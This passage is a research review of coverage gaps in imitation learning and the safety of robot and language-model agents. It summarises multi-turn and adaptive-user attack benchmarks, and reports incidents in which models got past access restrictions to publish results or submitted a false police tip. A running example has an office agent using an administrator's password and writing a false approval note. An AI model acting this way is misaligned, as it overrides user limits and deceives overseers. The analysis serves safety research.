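Some smaller datasets do contain many failures. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026) has 3,118 real-robot runs by trained policies, and 2,288 of them failed. The policies reached these failures by themselves, but the labels record only how well the task went, so a dropped sponge and a broken glass would both count as failures. *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025) has 5,202 runs for training models to explain failures and suggest corrections, and 4,545 of those runs failed. People were steering in all but 207 of the runs.

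*LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) comes closest to recovery data. It restored a simulator to recorded failure states, asked operators to continue from there, and counted a recovery as successful if the operator then achieved the original goal. This can be the wrong test for safety, because an operator who put down a slipping mug and stopped would not count as successful.

### Costs in place of demonstrations

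Much of the safety work on vision-language-action models uses penalties for unsafe events, such as collisions, instead of demonstrations. The robot is trained to do its task while keeping the total penalty low. These penalties are hard to obtain because camera recordings rarely come with a safety label for every step. In *ShieldVLA* (2026), a vision-language model supplies them by scoring safety against a written rubric. *SafeDojo* (2026) estimates the risk of collision with a video world model, which predicts how the scene will change after a given action.

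A cost function can apply in states that no operator demonstrated, but it doesn't specify the right action there. The learner has to find one by trial and error, on a robot or in simulation. The cost may also be wrong in those states. For example, a world model trained mainly on successful recordings would have few collisions to learn from and might predict them badly.

### Why careful experts leave danger out

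Even unfiltered demonstrations would contain little danger, because careful experts avoid it. *EnsembleDAgger* (2018) assumes that experts prefer to keep some distance from unsafe states, and concludes that a robot in an unfamiliar state is probably at higher risk. For example, an operator who always carries mugs well clear of the glass never shows how to move a mug away when it is a centimetre from the glass's rim.

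*Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (2022) gives a driving example in which the demonstrator always stays more than a safe distance behind the car in front. The learner does too, except that it occasionally accelerates by mistake and gets too close. A safety rule can block unsafe actions, but after the mistake the only safe action left is to pull onto the side strip. The demonstrator never drove there, so the learner has no data on how to return and stays there for good. If the chance of the mistake is 1% per step, the learner will make it within 100 steps in about 63% of runs. Similarly, a rule that blocked the office agent from using the administrator's password could prevent the harm but leave the agent with no example of how to continue.

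*SAFE-GIL* (2024) responds to this problem by deliberately pushing the expert towards danger while recording, so that the data include the expert's corrections.

Some safety-critical states are unavoidable, however, and even a careful expert will show those. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, trained an adversary to add small disturbances to a robot's movements, and measured how much the worst disturbance at each moment would raise the chance of failure. When the robot was picking up a hammer, the most critical moment came just before the grasp, as the gripper lined up with the handle. Every successful demonstration includes that moment. The study measured task failure, but the same should hold for harm. Expert demonstrations leave out dangers that the expert can avoid and recovery from errors that the expert doesn't make. Ciftci and colleagues note that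 collecting useful recovery data often requires demonstrators to anticipate the critical moments themselves.

For a language-model agent, refusing at the first turn is like taking the wide path around the glass. The expert never reaches turn 30 of the harmful task, so the data don't show what to do there if the learner accepts the request by mistake. They also don't help when the request was harmless and the danger appeared later, as with the password in the copied file.

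### Would a perfect copy need those states?

A learner that copied the expert perfectly would enter dangerous states no more often than the expert does. If the expert never entered them, the learner wouldn't need to know how to leave them. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) includes an idealised learner of this kind as a baseline. Its demonstrations are all safe, so its behaviour is guaranteed to be safe too, but the guarantee no longer holds if the task or the environment changes. In one driving test, all the demonstrations turned left or right, and the learner failed when the task was to drive straight on.

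The theorem of Foster and colleagues also counts against the argument. With enough demonstrations, and an expert that the learner can represent, the learner will seldom depart from the expert's behavior, even on a long task. The better the imitation, the less it matters that the data omit danger. But the imitation would have to be extremely good. If one departure in ten leads to harm, and the acceptable rate of harm is one run in 10,000, the learner can depart in only one run in 1,000. With 200 steps per run, that allows about one departure in every 200,000 steps.

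A perfect copy of the expert would also get into danger by chance. If the expert's grip slips beside a glass once in 20,000 runs, the copy's grip will slip just as often, and the copy will need to have learned what the expert does next. A set of 10,000 demonstrations has a 61% chance of containing no such slip. If a demonstration does include a slip and then fails, the developers may discard that demonstration.

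Careful behaviour can still reveal something about the danger it avoids. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (2023) proposes inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from an expert's behaviour what the expert is trying to achieve or avoid. If an operator steers a robot arm wide around a glass, the path suggests that hitting the glass would be harmful. If a learner inferred this and could predict the effects of its own movements, it might work out how to lower a slipped mug safely without ever seeing anyone do it. The paper begins with a toy experiment in a gridworld, which is far simpler than a kitchen table. The inference can also be wrong, because the operator may have taken the wide path only to keep the arm's elbow off the wall. A language-model agent can get a clearer clue from a written refusal that names the harm to be prevented, and the same reason may still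 apply at turn 30.

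## How can a coverage gap be measured?

Computing the coverage ratio C exactly requires the probability of every state under both the learner's distribution and the training data. Nobody has these probabilities for camera images, and for whole transcripts they give the enormous ratios described earlier. Researchers instead sample states from the learner and from the training data, choose a rule for how similar two states are, and compare the samples. Sampling the learner's states means running the learner, which the standard test of an imitation learner doesn't do because it uses only the expert's states.

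### Why held-out error misses the gap

In the standard test, developers set aside some demonstrations, train the learner on the rest, and check how well it predicts the expert's actions in the ones they set aside. The result estimates ε, the learner's average error over the states the expert visits. Errors in states the expert never visits don't affect the result.

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, tested whether error on held-out demonstrations predicts how often a low-cost robot arm succeeds at picking up a green ball and dropping it in a basket. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on between 12 and 200 demonstrations, scored 82 models on 25 held-out demonstrations, and compared the scores with 930 runs on the arm. The models with the lowest held-out error, a group of diffusion policies, succeeded in 3 of 110 runs. The arm never left its rest position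 in 96% of their runs. Held-out demonstrations cannot contain this failure because the person steering always moved the arm.

Training on the recordings encouraged staying still, because each one began with a pause during which that was the correct prediction. When Cowling cut these pauses from the training data, success rose from 2 of 40 runs to 34 of 70. The held-out scores became slightly worse, though they were measured on a different set of camera frames.

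Part of the mismatch comes from the scoring, because the diffusion policies had to predict only 24 steps ahead, while another kind of policy had to predict 100. Two vision-language-action models that both predicted 50 steps ahead make a fairer comparison. After 200 demonstrations, their held-out errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but one succeeded in 38% of its runs and the other in 73%. In runs where the arm started moving, their success rates were 71% and 73%. Held-out error was a good guide to performance in the situations the demonstrations showed, but it did not reflect failures in the one they left out.

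The same thing can happen with harmful behaviour. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) retrained chat models whose built-in refusals had been removed, using pairs of safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt. Qwen3-8B favoured the safe response in 86.1% of held-out pairs after one training method and 86.0% after another. On AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests from outside the training data, the two versions gave harmful responses 45.9% and 17.1% of the time.

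One remedy is to measure the error in states the learner itself reaches. Li and colleagues already ask the expert for an action at every state in their training rollouts, so comparing its answers with the learner's would take little extra work. But this requires an available expert, and it counts every disagreement as an error, even one that doesn't matter. For example, an office agent that asked the folder's owner for access would be marked wrong if the expert would have used the password.

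### Distance between histories

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how far language-model agents drift from their expert. The learners were two models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, trained to copy Claude 3.7 Sonnet at fixing software bugs. The researchers chose 10 bugs at random and generated 50 rollouts per model. At each turn, they passed the whole history so far to an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of 4,096 numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. They measured drift as the distance between the learner's lists and the expert's.

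For this they used the Fréchet distance, which replaces each set of points with a Gaussian, or bell curve, that has the same mean and spread. In one dimension, the squared distance between two Gaussians is

D² = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²,

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. If the means are 0 and 2 and the standard deviations 1 and 1.5, then D² = 4 + 0.25 = 4.25. In many dimensions the formula becomes

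D² = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes the spread in every direction, and Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal.

The distance between learner and expert dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then rose more slowly. Random subsets of the expert's own runs stayed very close to each other. So although the learners had been trained on the expert's transcripts, they moved away from the expert as the task went on, as the theory of compounding error would predict.

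The size of the distance is harder to interpret, because each Gaussian was fitted to only ten histories. The same distance is a standard tool for evaluating image generators, where researchers usually compute it from 10,000 or 50,000 images in 2,048 dimensions. *MIND* (2026) warns that the fitted covariance is incomplete whenever there are no more points than dimensions. Ten points vary in at most nine directions, so a Gaussian fitted to them has no spread in the other 4,087 directions.

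Small samples also inflate the distance. If two independent sets of ten histories come from the same distribution, their averages will still differ by chance, with an expected squared difference equal to a fifth of the distribution's total variance. Averaging over many pairs of sets, as Lauffer and colleagues did, doesn't remove this inflation, because a squared difference is never negative. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) cites an example in 2,048 dimensions where even estimates from 50,000 samples consistently rank two distributions in the wrong order.

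Comparing the expert with itself is a useful check, since those comparisons also used small samples and still gave low distances. But *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) notes that the inflation depends on the model under evaluation as well as the number of samples. If the learner's runs become more varied than the expert's, the inflation grows. Comparing the learner with itself at each turn would measure the increase.

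Another problem with late turns is that runs end at different times. An agent stuck in a loop is still running at turn 60, long after one that quickly fixed the bug has finished. Some of the late rise may therefore come from a change in which runs remain, so the curve's direction is more reliable than its height.

Even a perfect estimate of this distance would not give the coverage ratio. The distance is the same in both directions, so it also grows when the expert reaches states that the learner never does. Suppose the expert sometimes starts by running the tests and sometimes by reading the code, while the learner always starts by reading the code. The distance is above zero even though the expert's runs cover everything the learner does. The comparison also uses fresh expert runs on the same ten bugs, so it doesn't test whether the training data include a similar situation from some other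 bug.

The measured gap also depends heavily on which histories the embedding model places close together. The office agent's false note at step 12 is one sentence in a long history, so it might barely change the embedding's 4,096 numbers, while a habit of writing longer explanations could change them at every turn.

### Training a classifier to find the difference

Another way to compare two samples is to train a classifier to tell them apart. If it does no better than guessing on new examples, the samples are probably alike in the features it uses. The usual score, called AUC, is the chance that the classifier ranks a random example from the second sample above a random one from the first. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

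This test is closely related to C. Suppose a classifier sees equal numbers of states from the learner's rollouts and from the training data, and correctly estimates the probability p that a given state came from the rollouts. Then

d_learner(s) / d_data(s) = p / (1 − p).

A state with p = 0.99 is 99 times as common in the rollouts as in the data. Unlike the Fréchet distance, this ratio is one-sided and can identify particular states that the data under-represent. The hard part is estimating p accurately near 1, where the gaps are.

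Kumar and colleagues used a classifier to compare their training prompts with three benchmarks of harmful requests. The AUC was 0.998 for AdvBench, 0.978 for SorryBench and 0.964 for HEx-PHI. It was 0.503 when they compared one half of the training prompts with the other.

Differences unrelated to safety can produce scores this high. The AdvBench requests printed in the paper are commands, such as one to outline a plan for stealing a company's information, while the printed examples from the training sources are questions, such as how to hide a licence plate. A classifier might separate many of the prompts by grammar alone.

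The researchers therefore also sorted the prompts by type of harm. Some categories each made up less than 5% of the training prompts. Together, these categories made up 14% of the training prompts but 39% of the test prompts. Malware and cyberattacks, for example, made up 2.1% of the training prompts and 11.8% of the test prompts. After standard training, the models gave harmful responses to 29.7% of test prompts in the under-5% categories and 16.5% in the others.

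This links a measured coverage gap to a safety outcome, but the gap may not fully explain the outcome. Among the categories with little training data, two of those with the highest rates of harmful responses were political campaigning (43.5%) and professional advice from an unqualified source (42.3%), where a harmful request can look much like an ordinary one. Child sexual abuse was the rarest category in training, at 0.9%, yet the models gave no harmful responses to it.

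The training method also had a large effect. When the models trained in stages, from easy examples to hard ones, the rates fell to 7.5% in the thin categories and 4.4% in the others. The mix of categories was the same, so a measure of the data alone could not have predicted the improvement.

All of these are chat prompts, so the gap is between training requests and test requests, and none of it results from a model's own earlier actions. For an agent, the same test would compare states from rollouts with states from demonstrations, matched for length. If the demonstrations last 9 turns and the rollouts 40, a classifier could tell the two apart almost perfectly by counting words.

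### How close is the nearest demonstration?

For robots, some differences between states are physical distances. Cowling used a fixed front camera to locate the green ball at the start of each recording, and measured the distance from each of ten test positions to the nearest position in the training data. The median distance was 25 mm with 12 demonstrations and 5 mm with 200. With 200 demonstrations, no test position was more than 11 mm from a demonstrated one.

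Across the ten positions, the rank correlation between success rate and distance from the 12-demonstration set was −0.63, where −1 would mean that success fell with every increase in distance. With so few positions, this correlation could be due to chance. The easiest position was 9 mm from the nearest demonstrated ball and had a 45% success rate, while the hardest was 60 mm away and had a 22% success rate. The correlation was −0.53 for models trained on 12 demonstrations and +0.15 for those trained on 200.

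Once every position had a demonstration close to it, distance no longer explained the remaining failures. A test could match a recording's ball position to within millimetres and still differ from the recordings in other ways. The room was darker during the tests, and this seems to have mattered. In a separate test under brighter light, diffusion policies trained on the full recordings started moving in 16 of 50 runs, compared with 2 of 50 for the same models in dim light.

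Cowling's map also covers only the start of each run. It wouldn't show that the data lack examples of a ball that has rolled away after a failed grasp. Measuring that gap would require tracking the ball and the arm's position and grip throughout every rollout and demonstration.

### How varied is the dataset?

Some measures score the demonstrations alone. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DISCODEMO*, use the Vendi score, which can be read as the number of effectively different trajectories in a set. To compute it for m trajectories, put the similarity of every pair, from 0 to 1, into an m × m matrix K. If the eigenvalues of K/m are λ₁ to λₘ, then

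Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

A set of four identical trajectories scores 1, a set of four with nothing in common scores 4, and a set of two duplicate pairs scores 2. The researchers judged similarity by the movements of the gripper and the object it handles.

One study compared seven ways of generating 3,000 successful demonstrations in simulation, and trained the same vision-language-action model on each set. The rank correlation between a dataset's score and the trained model's success was 0.86 for putting a banana in a bowl and 0.79 for stacking cubes. It was 0.50 and 0.43 for two peg-insertion tasks, and 0.50 for the average over all tasks. With only seven datasets, a correlation of 0.50 could easily be due to chance.

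Higher-scoring datasets did not always produce more successful models. In cube stacking, a dataset made by perturbing human demonstrations scored higher than the researchers' own, but the model trained on it succeeded in 42.0% of runs, compared with 56.7% for the model trained on their dataset. When the researchers set their generator to produce increasingly varied solutions, average success rose at first and then fell.

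*Diversity You Can Actually Measure* (Sirigiri, de Lara and colleagues, 2026) computes a similar score from the shape of each trajectory, including its camera images, and reports larger correlations with success, from 0.74 to 1.00. But the subsets it compares also differ in size, and adding demonstrations tends to raise both the score and the success rate. Comparing a varied subset with a random subset of the same size is a better test. In simulation, varied subsets clearly did better than random ones for picking up a can. For a harder task in which robot arms had to transport an object, they did no better or slightly worse with few demonstrations, and showed signs of an advantage only with more.

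These scores are easy to compute because they don't require running the learner. For the same reason, they can't show whether the data cover the states the learner will reach. If an operator recorded 500 different wide paths around the wine glass, the dataset would be more varied but still have no example of a slipped mug. The shape measure that Sirigiri and colleagues use also ignores speed unless the data include it. Without speed data, the measure could fail to distinguish a mug moving slowly past the glass from one moving fast along the same path.

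### Where a mistake is costly

None of these measures takes account of what happens if the learner acts wrongly. Ciftci and colleagues supply part of this with the adversary described earlier, which searches for the small disturbance most likely to make a run fail. If F(s, a) is an estimate of how likely the run is to fail after action a in state s, their measure is

criticality(s) = max over small disturbances δ of F(s, a_expert + δ) − F(s, a_expert).

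A second network learns to estimate F from the runs that the adversary disturbs.

The researchers tested the measure by giving critical states more weight in behaviour cloning. Average success across four simulated tasks rose from 48.5% to 61.5%. On a real arm, a vision-language-action model improved from 56% to 76% at stacking cubes and from 56% to 88% at hanging a roll of tape, with 25 runs for each result. In simulated cube stacking, the ordinary learner tended to make larger errors in the more critical states, and the weighting reduced its errors in those states. The weighting didn't help with inserting a peg, where the learner was already accurate at the critical moments.

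Simpler guesses about which states matter did much worse. Giving more weight to states in which the gripper was close to the object reduced average success to 2.0%. Closeness did not distinguish the moments after the grasp when errors matter from those when they don't.

Measuring criticality requires the robot to act under disturbances designed to make it fail. The real arm needed 50 such runs for the cubes and 150 for the tape. These runs may be acceptable with cubes, but less so near a fragile object such as a wine glass. The scores also apply only to demonstrated states, and Ciftci and colleagues note that their method can't discover recovery behaviour that the data lack. But it can show where a missing recovery would probably matter most, such as just after a bad grasp, which would help an operator decide what to record.

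The measure would need changes before it would be very useful for assessing safety. F counts only task failures. It could easily be redefined to count harm instead, but harm may be much rarer, and estimating F would then take more runs. It also isn't clear what would count as a small disturbance for a language-model agent, because changing one word of a tool call might make no difference or might delete the wrong folder.

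### Distance and danger

D² can be larger for a harmless learner than for a dangerous one. Suppose a single number summarises each history, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the expert's runs. A harmless learner writes in a slightly different style, which shifts every history by 0.5, so its D² is 0.25. A dangerous learner matches the expert exactly, except that in 1% of runs it uses the administrator's password, which shifts those histories by 5. Its mean is 0.05 and its standard deviation about 1.12, so its D² is about 0.016, roughly a fifteenth of the harmless learner's.

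The classifier scores also don't match the rates of harmful responses. AdvBench was the easiest of the three benchmarks to tell apart from the training prompts. Yet after standard training, Yi-1.5-9B gave harmful responses to 2.1% of AdvBench requests, far below its rates on the other two benchmarks. LLaMA-3-8B also did best on AdvBench, while Qwen3-8B did worst there, giving harmful responses to 45.9% of requests.

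Of these studies' results, only Kumar and colleagues' comparison by category relates coverage to a safety outcome, and it concerns chat. Lauffer and colleagues measured no safety outcome, and the robot correlations are all with task success. Park and colleagues recorded unwanted contact between the robot and its surroundings, which their safety measures reduced from 21.3 to 6.8 newton-seconds in the banana task. But those figures describe the demonstrations, and the researchers did not relate them to coverage.

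A measure of danger would have to combine how often the learner reaches each group of states, how often it acts unsafely there, and how much harm follows:

expected harm per step = sum over groups g of d_learner(g) × P(unsafe action | g) × harm(g).

For the office agent, one group of states might be permission errors that occur when the agent can access a password. If the agent is in such a state at one step in 1,000 and acts unsafely in half of those cases, about 10% of 200-step runs will include at least one unsafe act. Observing 20 of these states would take about 100 ordinary runs, and someone would first have to think to look for them.

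## Do language-model agents become less safe as a task grows longer?

Lauffer and colleagues found that an agent's history moves away from the expert's as a task goes on, so one might expect its behaviour to become less safe too. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether it does. To lengthen the task, some researchers add harmless work, some add text, and others give an attacker more turns. Developers have also watched agents keep trying after being blocked.

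### Harmless work before a harmful request

Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, wrote 400 user requests that ask an agent to do something harmful with its tools, such as committing fraud or exposing private data. The requests cover 16 simulated settings, including a bank account, an email inbox and a healthcare portal. Before each request, the agent completes between 0 and 20 ordinary tasks with the same tools, like checking a balance or reading a message. A judge model then classifies the whole run by whether the agent did the harmful thing or intended to.

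All seven models in the test were safer after 20 tasks than at the start. Llama-3.1-8B acted safely in 5.7% of cases when the harmful request came first and in 57.8% when it came after 20 tasks, with 33 points of that gain coming from the first task. Qwen3-4B improved more gradually, from 44.1% to 72.5%. Gemma4-26B, the safest of the seven, rose from 82.9% to 91.8%. Twenty warm-up tasks also raised safety on AgentHarm by 23 points on average. These are all open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the effect could be smaller or absent in the leading models.

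To find the cause, Sun and colleagues rewrote the history. Restoring only the user's requests to 20 empty turns raised safety by 17 points on average, and restoring only the agent's replies raised it by 8. With the requests in place, the replies didn't need to be real to improve safety. Llama-3.3-70B reached 62% safety with its own replies in the history, 86% when a short phrase of agreement replaced each one, and 80% when random text did. Qwen3.5-9B was one exception to this pattern, as random text on both sides raised its safety by 24 points, compared with 14 for real tasks.

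Some of the safety in the rewritten histories may come from agents that have stopped calling tools. Llama-3.1-8B reached 92% safety when its history was full of agreeable phrases, but its accuracy on API-Bank, a test of harmless tool use, fell from 78% to 50%. Sun and colleagues think such a history teaches the model to answer in words instead. This can't explain the main result, because real warm-up tasks left ordinary tool use about as good as before. They guess that a run of ordinary requests activates a more cautious "agent persona".

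The finding weakens the argument that compounding error will make agents less safe over time, because compounding error works through the agent's own past actions, and here those affected safety less than the user's requests did. But the past actions were ordinary tool calls on separate tasks. None of the histories was designed to contain anything like the office agent's false note that the user had approved full access to the drive.

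To make an agent less compliant at the start, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on AgentAlign, the dataset of refusals and harmless tasks described earlier. The model scored high on safety, but its accuracy on a test of multi-step tool use fell from 64% to 17%. They recommend having each agent complete five to ten ordinary tasks before it receives a request that might be harmful. Agents already behave better after such tasks, so this approach adds no demonstrations.

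### More text in the context

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, varied the amount of text without giving the agent any extra work. They inserted 1,000 to 200,000 tokens of padding before or after the task description in AgentHarm tasks. The padding was random tokens, fiction, Wikipedia articles related to the task, or descriptions of other tasks.

When random tokens were added after the task, refusal rates changed differently across models. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without padding and about 40% at 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast started at about 80%. Its rate fell to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but to about half its starting rate according to the results section. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high throughout.

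These shifts probably reflect confusion more than caution. At 200,000 tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless versions of the tasks had dropped from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's had dropped to zero. An agent that can't complete tasks is not very dangerous, even if it has stopped refusing. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. An agent that refused less while staying capable would be more worrying. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed a mild form of this pattern up to 50,000 tokens, when its refusals fell slightly and its score on harmful tasks rose.

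Padding did less damage before the task description than after it, at least for the two models tested with both positions. Sun and colleagues also put their harmless work before the harmful request, so the request was always the most recent thing in the context. But a long-running agent's instructions often come at the start, and every tool result pushes them further back.

The number of steps matters separately from the amount of text. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) gave nine models, mostly small or old ones, sequences of dependent operations such as updates to a set of account balances. Success fell as the sequences got longer. It fell faster when Mittal shortened the context to the recent turns and a carried-over record of the state, so a long context was not the main problem. The study measured only task success, not safety, but it suggests a limit to the cold-start result.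 Sun and colleagues' warm-up tasks were independent requests, whereas in a task such as a file migration, a mistake at step 12 can spoil step 40.

Shortening the context could also remove a safety constraint, such as the user's request at step 3 that nobody open the legal department's folders.

### More turns for an attacker

Attackers can use extra turns to hide what they want. *Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) took 365 harmful tasks for agents with tools such as a browser, a terminal or a database, and used a model to rewrite each task as a series of requests, many of which look harmless one at a time. Its benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, counts an attack as successful if the agent completes the harmful task. Spreading the harm over several turns raised the success rate for every model tested, by 16 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 8.8 points for DeepSeek-v3.2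 to 27.1 for Claude-4.5-Sonnet. It was 14.2 points even for GPT-5.2, which reasons before it acts.

The series average only 3.2 turns, so length is probably not the cause. The difference is how much of the harm the agent could see in any one request. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) compares benchmarks by the share of a run that advances the attack. In MT-AgentRisk, every turn does. In ASEval, which plants instructions in otherwise harmless runs, about a quarter of the user turns and tool responses do. In the cold-start test, only the last request does, and it states the whole harmful task.

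Another experiment by Li, Yu and colleagues seems to contradict the cold-start result, in which harmless work made agents safer. In 70 of the tasks, run with Claude-4.5-Sonnet, they inserted unrelated simple tasks between the turns of each attack, and the attacks succeeded more often. The two experiments used different models, but they also put the harmless work in different places. Sun and colleagues put it before a complete request, while Li, Yu and colleagues put it between pieces of an attack that the agent has to connect. Both results would make sense if harmless work makes an agent warier of the current request but less likely to connect it with one from several turns earlier. Nobody has yet tested this by moving the same harmless tasks around within the same attacks.

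*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) uses longer attacks, with runs averaging 14.7 turns. It tests 13 models in 35 scenarios with 22 families of attack. In many of the attacks, a second model plays the user and reacts to what the agent does. For example, it may claim to have a manager's approval after the agent asks for authorisation. The paper measures the share of runs in which the agent does something the scenario's policy prohibits.

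| Turns allowed | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-4o | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% | 18% |
| 4 | 1% | 11% | 35% |
| 8 | 1% | 17% | 47% |
| Full run | 2% | 22% | 58% |

Rates like these would rise even if an agent's caution never changed, because each extra turn is another chance to fail and no later turn can undo a failure. Among GPT-4o's runs that were still safe, about 2.2% failed per turn over turns 2 to 4, about 1.7% over turns 5 to 8, and about 0.9% after that, if a full run has the average length. So the risk per turn fell by more than half while the total risk kept growing. This doesn't necessarily mean GPT-4o became more careful, because the scenarios in which it is easiest to attack drop out first. BLINDSPOT measures harm over a whole run and the cold-start test measures the response to a single request, so their results can both be right.

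The low rates at the first turn are partly due to how the tests are designed. Llama-3.3-70B acted unsafely in 1% of BLINDSPOT runs when it had only one turn, but in about 76% of Sun and colleagues' cases when the harmful request came first. Many BLINDSPOT attacks open with a legitimate request, and only 3 of the 22 families are classed as one-shot, so the agent often has little opportunity to act unsafely at the start. Asif and colleagues also traced when failures happened, but in only 16 unsafe runs. None of the failures occurred in the first four turns, and half had occurred by turn 11.

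A better test of pressure is their comparison with a simulated user who cannot see the agent's previous response. With GPT-4o, 11% of runs were unsafe against this user and 22% against the adaptive one. With Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 1% and 4%. The states an agent reaches therefore depend on the user as well as the policy. An adaptive attacker can steer d_learner towards the states in which the agent behaves worst, even if those states are rare in ordinary use. A coverage ratio estimated from cooperative users could be far too low for such an attacker.

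### Persistence after a block

Long runs can also go wrong without an attacker. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not caught, and the company paused access.

In one case, a user told a model to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for publishing them. After about an hour, the model got past the restrictions on outside access and published the results. Earlier models were less persistent and had given up on that part of the task, so an evaluation of them would have ended at the access restrictions, with no examples of what a model does after an hour of failed attempts.

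Persistence can raise the risk of a whole run even if each attempt is no riskier than before. Suppose one in 200 attempts to get past a block is something the user would have forbidden. A model that gives up after two attempts then has about a 1% chance of doing something forbidden during the run, compared with about 39% for a model that makes 100 attempts.

OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts. It trained the model to remember them better, and reports that the model then stayed aligned through longer rollouts. At the same time, it built new evaluations from the incidents, gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing, and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause the session. Many of its earlier controls checked one action at a time, which can miss a series of acceptable steps that leads to an unacceptable result.

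OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning the model in a small set of the environments where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. One of these was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop. It timed out before it ran, so the low-severity rating may be partly due to luck.

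The retest is useful because it uses situations the model had actually reached, but it can't establish much about the effect of training. OpenAI gives no counts. The reruns were also not exact repeats, because the model acts partly at random and OpenAI could reconstruct the environments only imperfectly. A rerun might go well because the model never reached the same problem. OpenAI was testing the monitoring system, so the result doesn't show how much the training on remembering instructions contributed. By 20 July 2026, several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

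Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports related behaviour, with Claude working around restrictions or submitting sensitive forms on real websites. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal impact. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), Anthropic describes most of them as "persistence". The term means that Claude finds it can't do a task as set and gets around whatever is blocking it instead of giving up. Anthropic is changing its training in response.

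Unintended actions can also happen in short tasks, as the false tip shows. Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a police form about an unsolved murder. Filling in a form takes only a few steps. Long tasks give an agent more chances to run into a restriction and more time to keep trying, but an agent can respond wrongly as soon as it meets one. Neither company reports how many long runs went well, so their incidents can't show how the risk per step changes with task length.

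### Which of these failures are coverage gaps?

None of these experiments measures coverage directly. Outsiders can test how a model behaves in a given state, but they can seldom check whether its unpublished training data included similar states.

A coverage gap does not easily explain the cold-start result. The unsafe behaviour occurs at the first request of a fresh session, which is one of the most common states for an agent and where refusal demonstrations usually occur. There could still be a gap if most of a model's refusals in training came from chats without tools. But the model behaves more safely after a few unrelated tasks, which suggests that it had already learned much of the safer behaviour and failed to apply it.

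*When Refusals Fail* has the opposite problem, because its random padding is surely rare in training data, but deployed agents don't normally encounter 200,000 random tokens. A general loss of ability explains most of what happened to GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast. Padding with the agent's own notes and tool results would better test the agent in states it reaches by itself.

MT-AgentRisk is a stronger candidate for evidence of a coverage gap. Real users can spread a harmful task over several requests, whereas the refusals in datasets such as AgentAlign respond to requests that are harmful as written. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) cut attack success to below 8% by training on states from such multi-request runs, which also suggests a gap. But the agents may have seen enough examples of the harm and failed to connect the requests.

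OpenAI's report gives the clearest evidence of a coverage gap, but only in the company's evaluations. OpenAI knew what its tests contained, and the new model reached situations they had left out. It is less certain whether the training data had the same gap. The model may have lacked examples of stopping after a long series of failures, or it may have lost track of the instruction to stop.

To help separate these two explanations, researchers could save an agent's history just before it breaks a rule, then continue from that point many times, with and without a reminder of the rule. If the office agent asks the folder's owner for access when reminded that it may use only its own account, forgetting is the more likely cause, and training it to keep track of instructions should help. If it uses the administrator's password despite the reminder, better memory won't be enough, and it may need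 demonstrations of what to do at a locked folder after 39 steps of work.

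## Does safe behaviour carry over to situations no demonstration shows?

If a model learned the principle behind its safety demonstrations, the data would not need to include every state the model reaches. An office agent that had only refused harmful requests in chat might still leave the administrator's password alone at step 40, because using it would also be wrong. The limit C × ε on the learner's error describes the worst case, in which the learner gets the under-represented states wrong, and a learner that generalises well could do far better. Researchers have found that safe behaviour sometimes carries over surprisingly far and sometimes fails as soon as the setting changes.

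### From chat to tools

A model that refuses a harmful request in chat may still act on it when given tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models harmful requests as plain chat, then matching requests along with tools that could, for example, wire money or change a student's grade. The models refused between 44% and 76% of the chat versions. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call once it had tools. The 10% figure is for Command R 7B, which made a tool call on only 11% of harmful requests. All of those calls were unsafe.

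The tool versions of the matching requests told the model which tools to use, so differences in wording may explain some of the gap. A safety reminder in the system prompt cut the rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. As with the agents that became safer after a few harmless tasks, Gemma's drop suggests that the model had already learned much of the safe behaviour.

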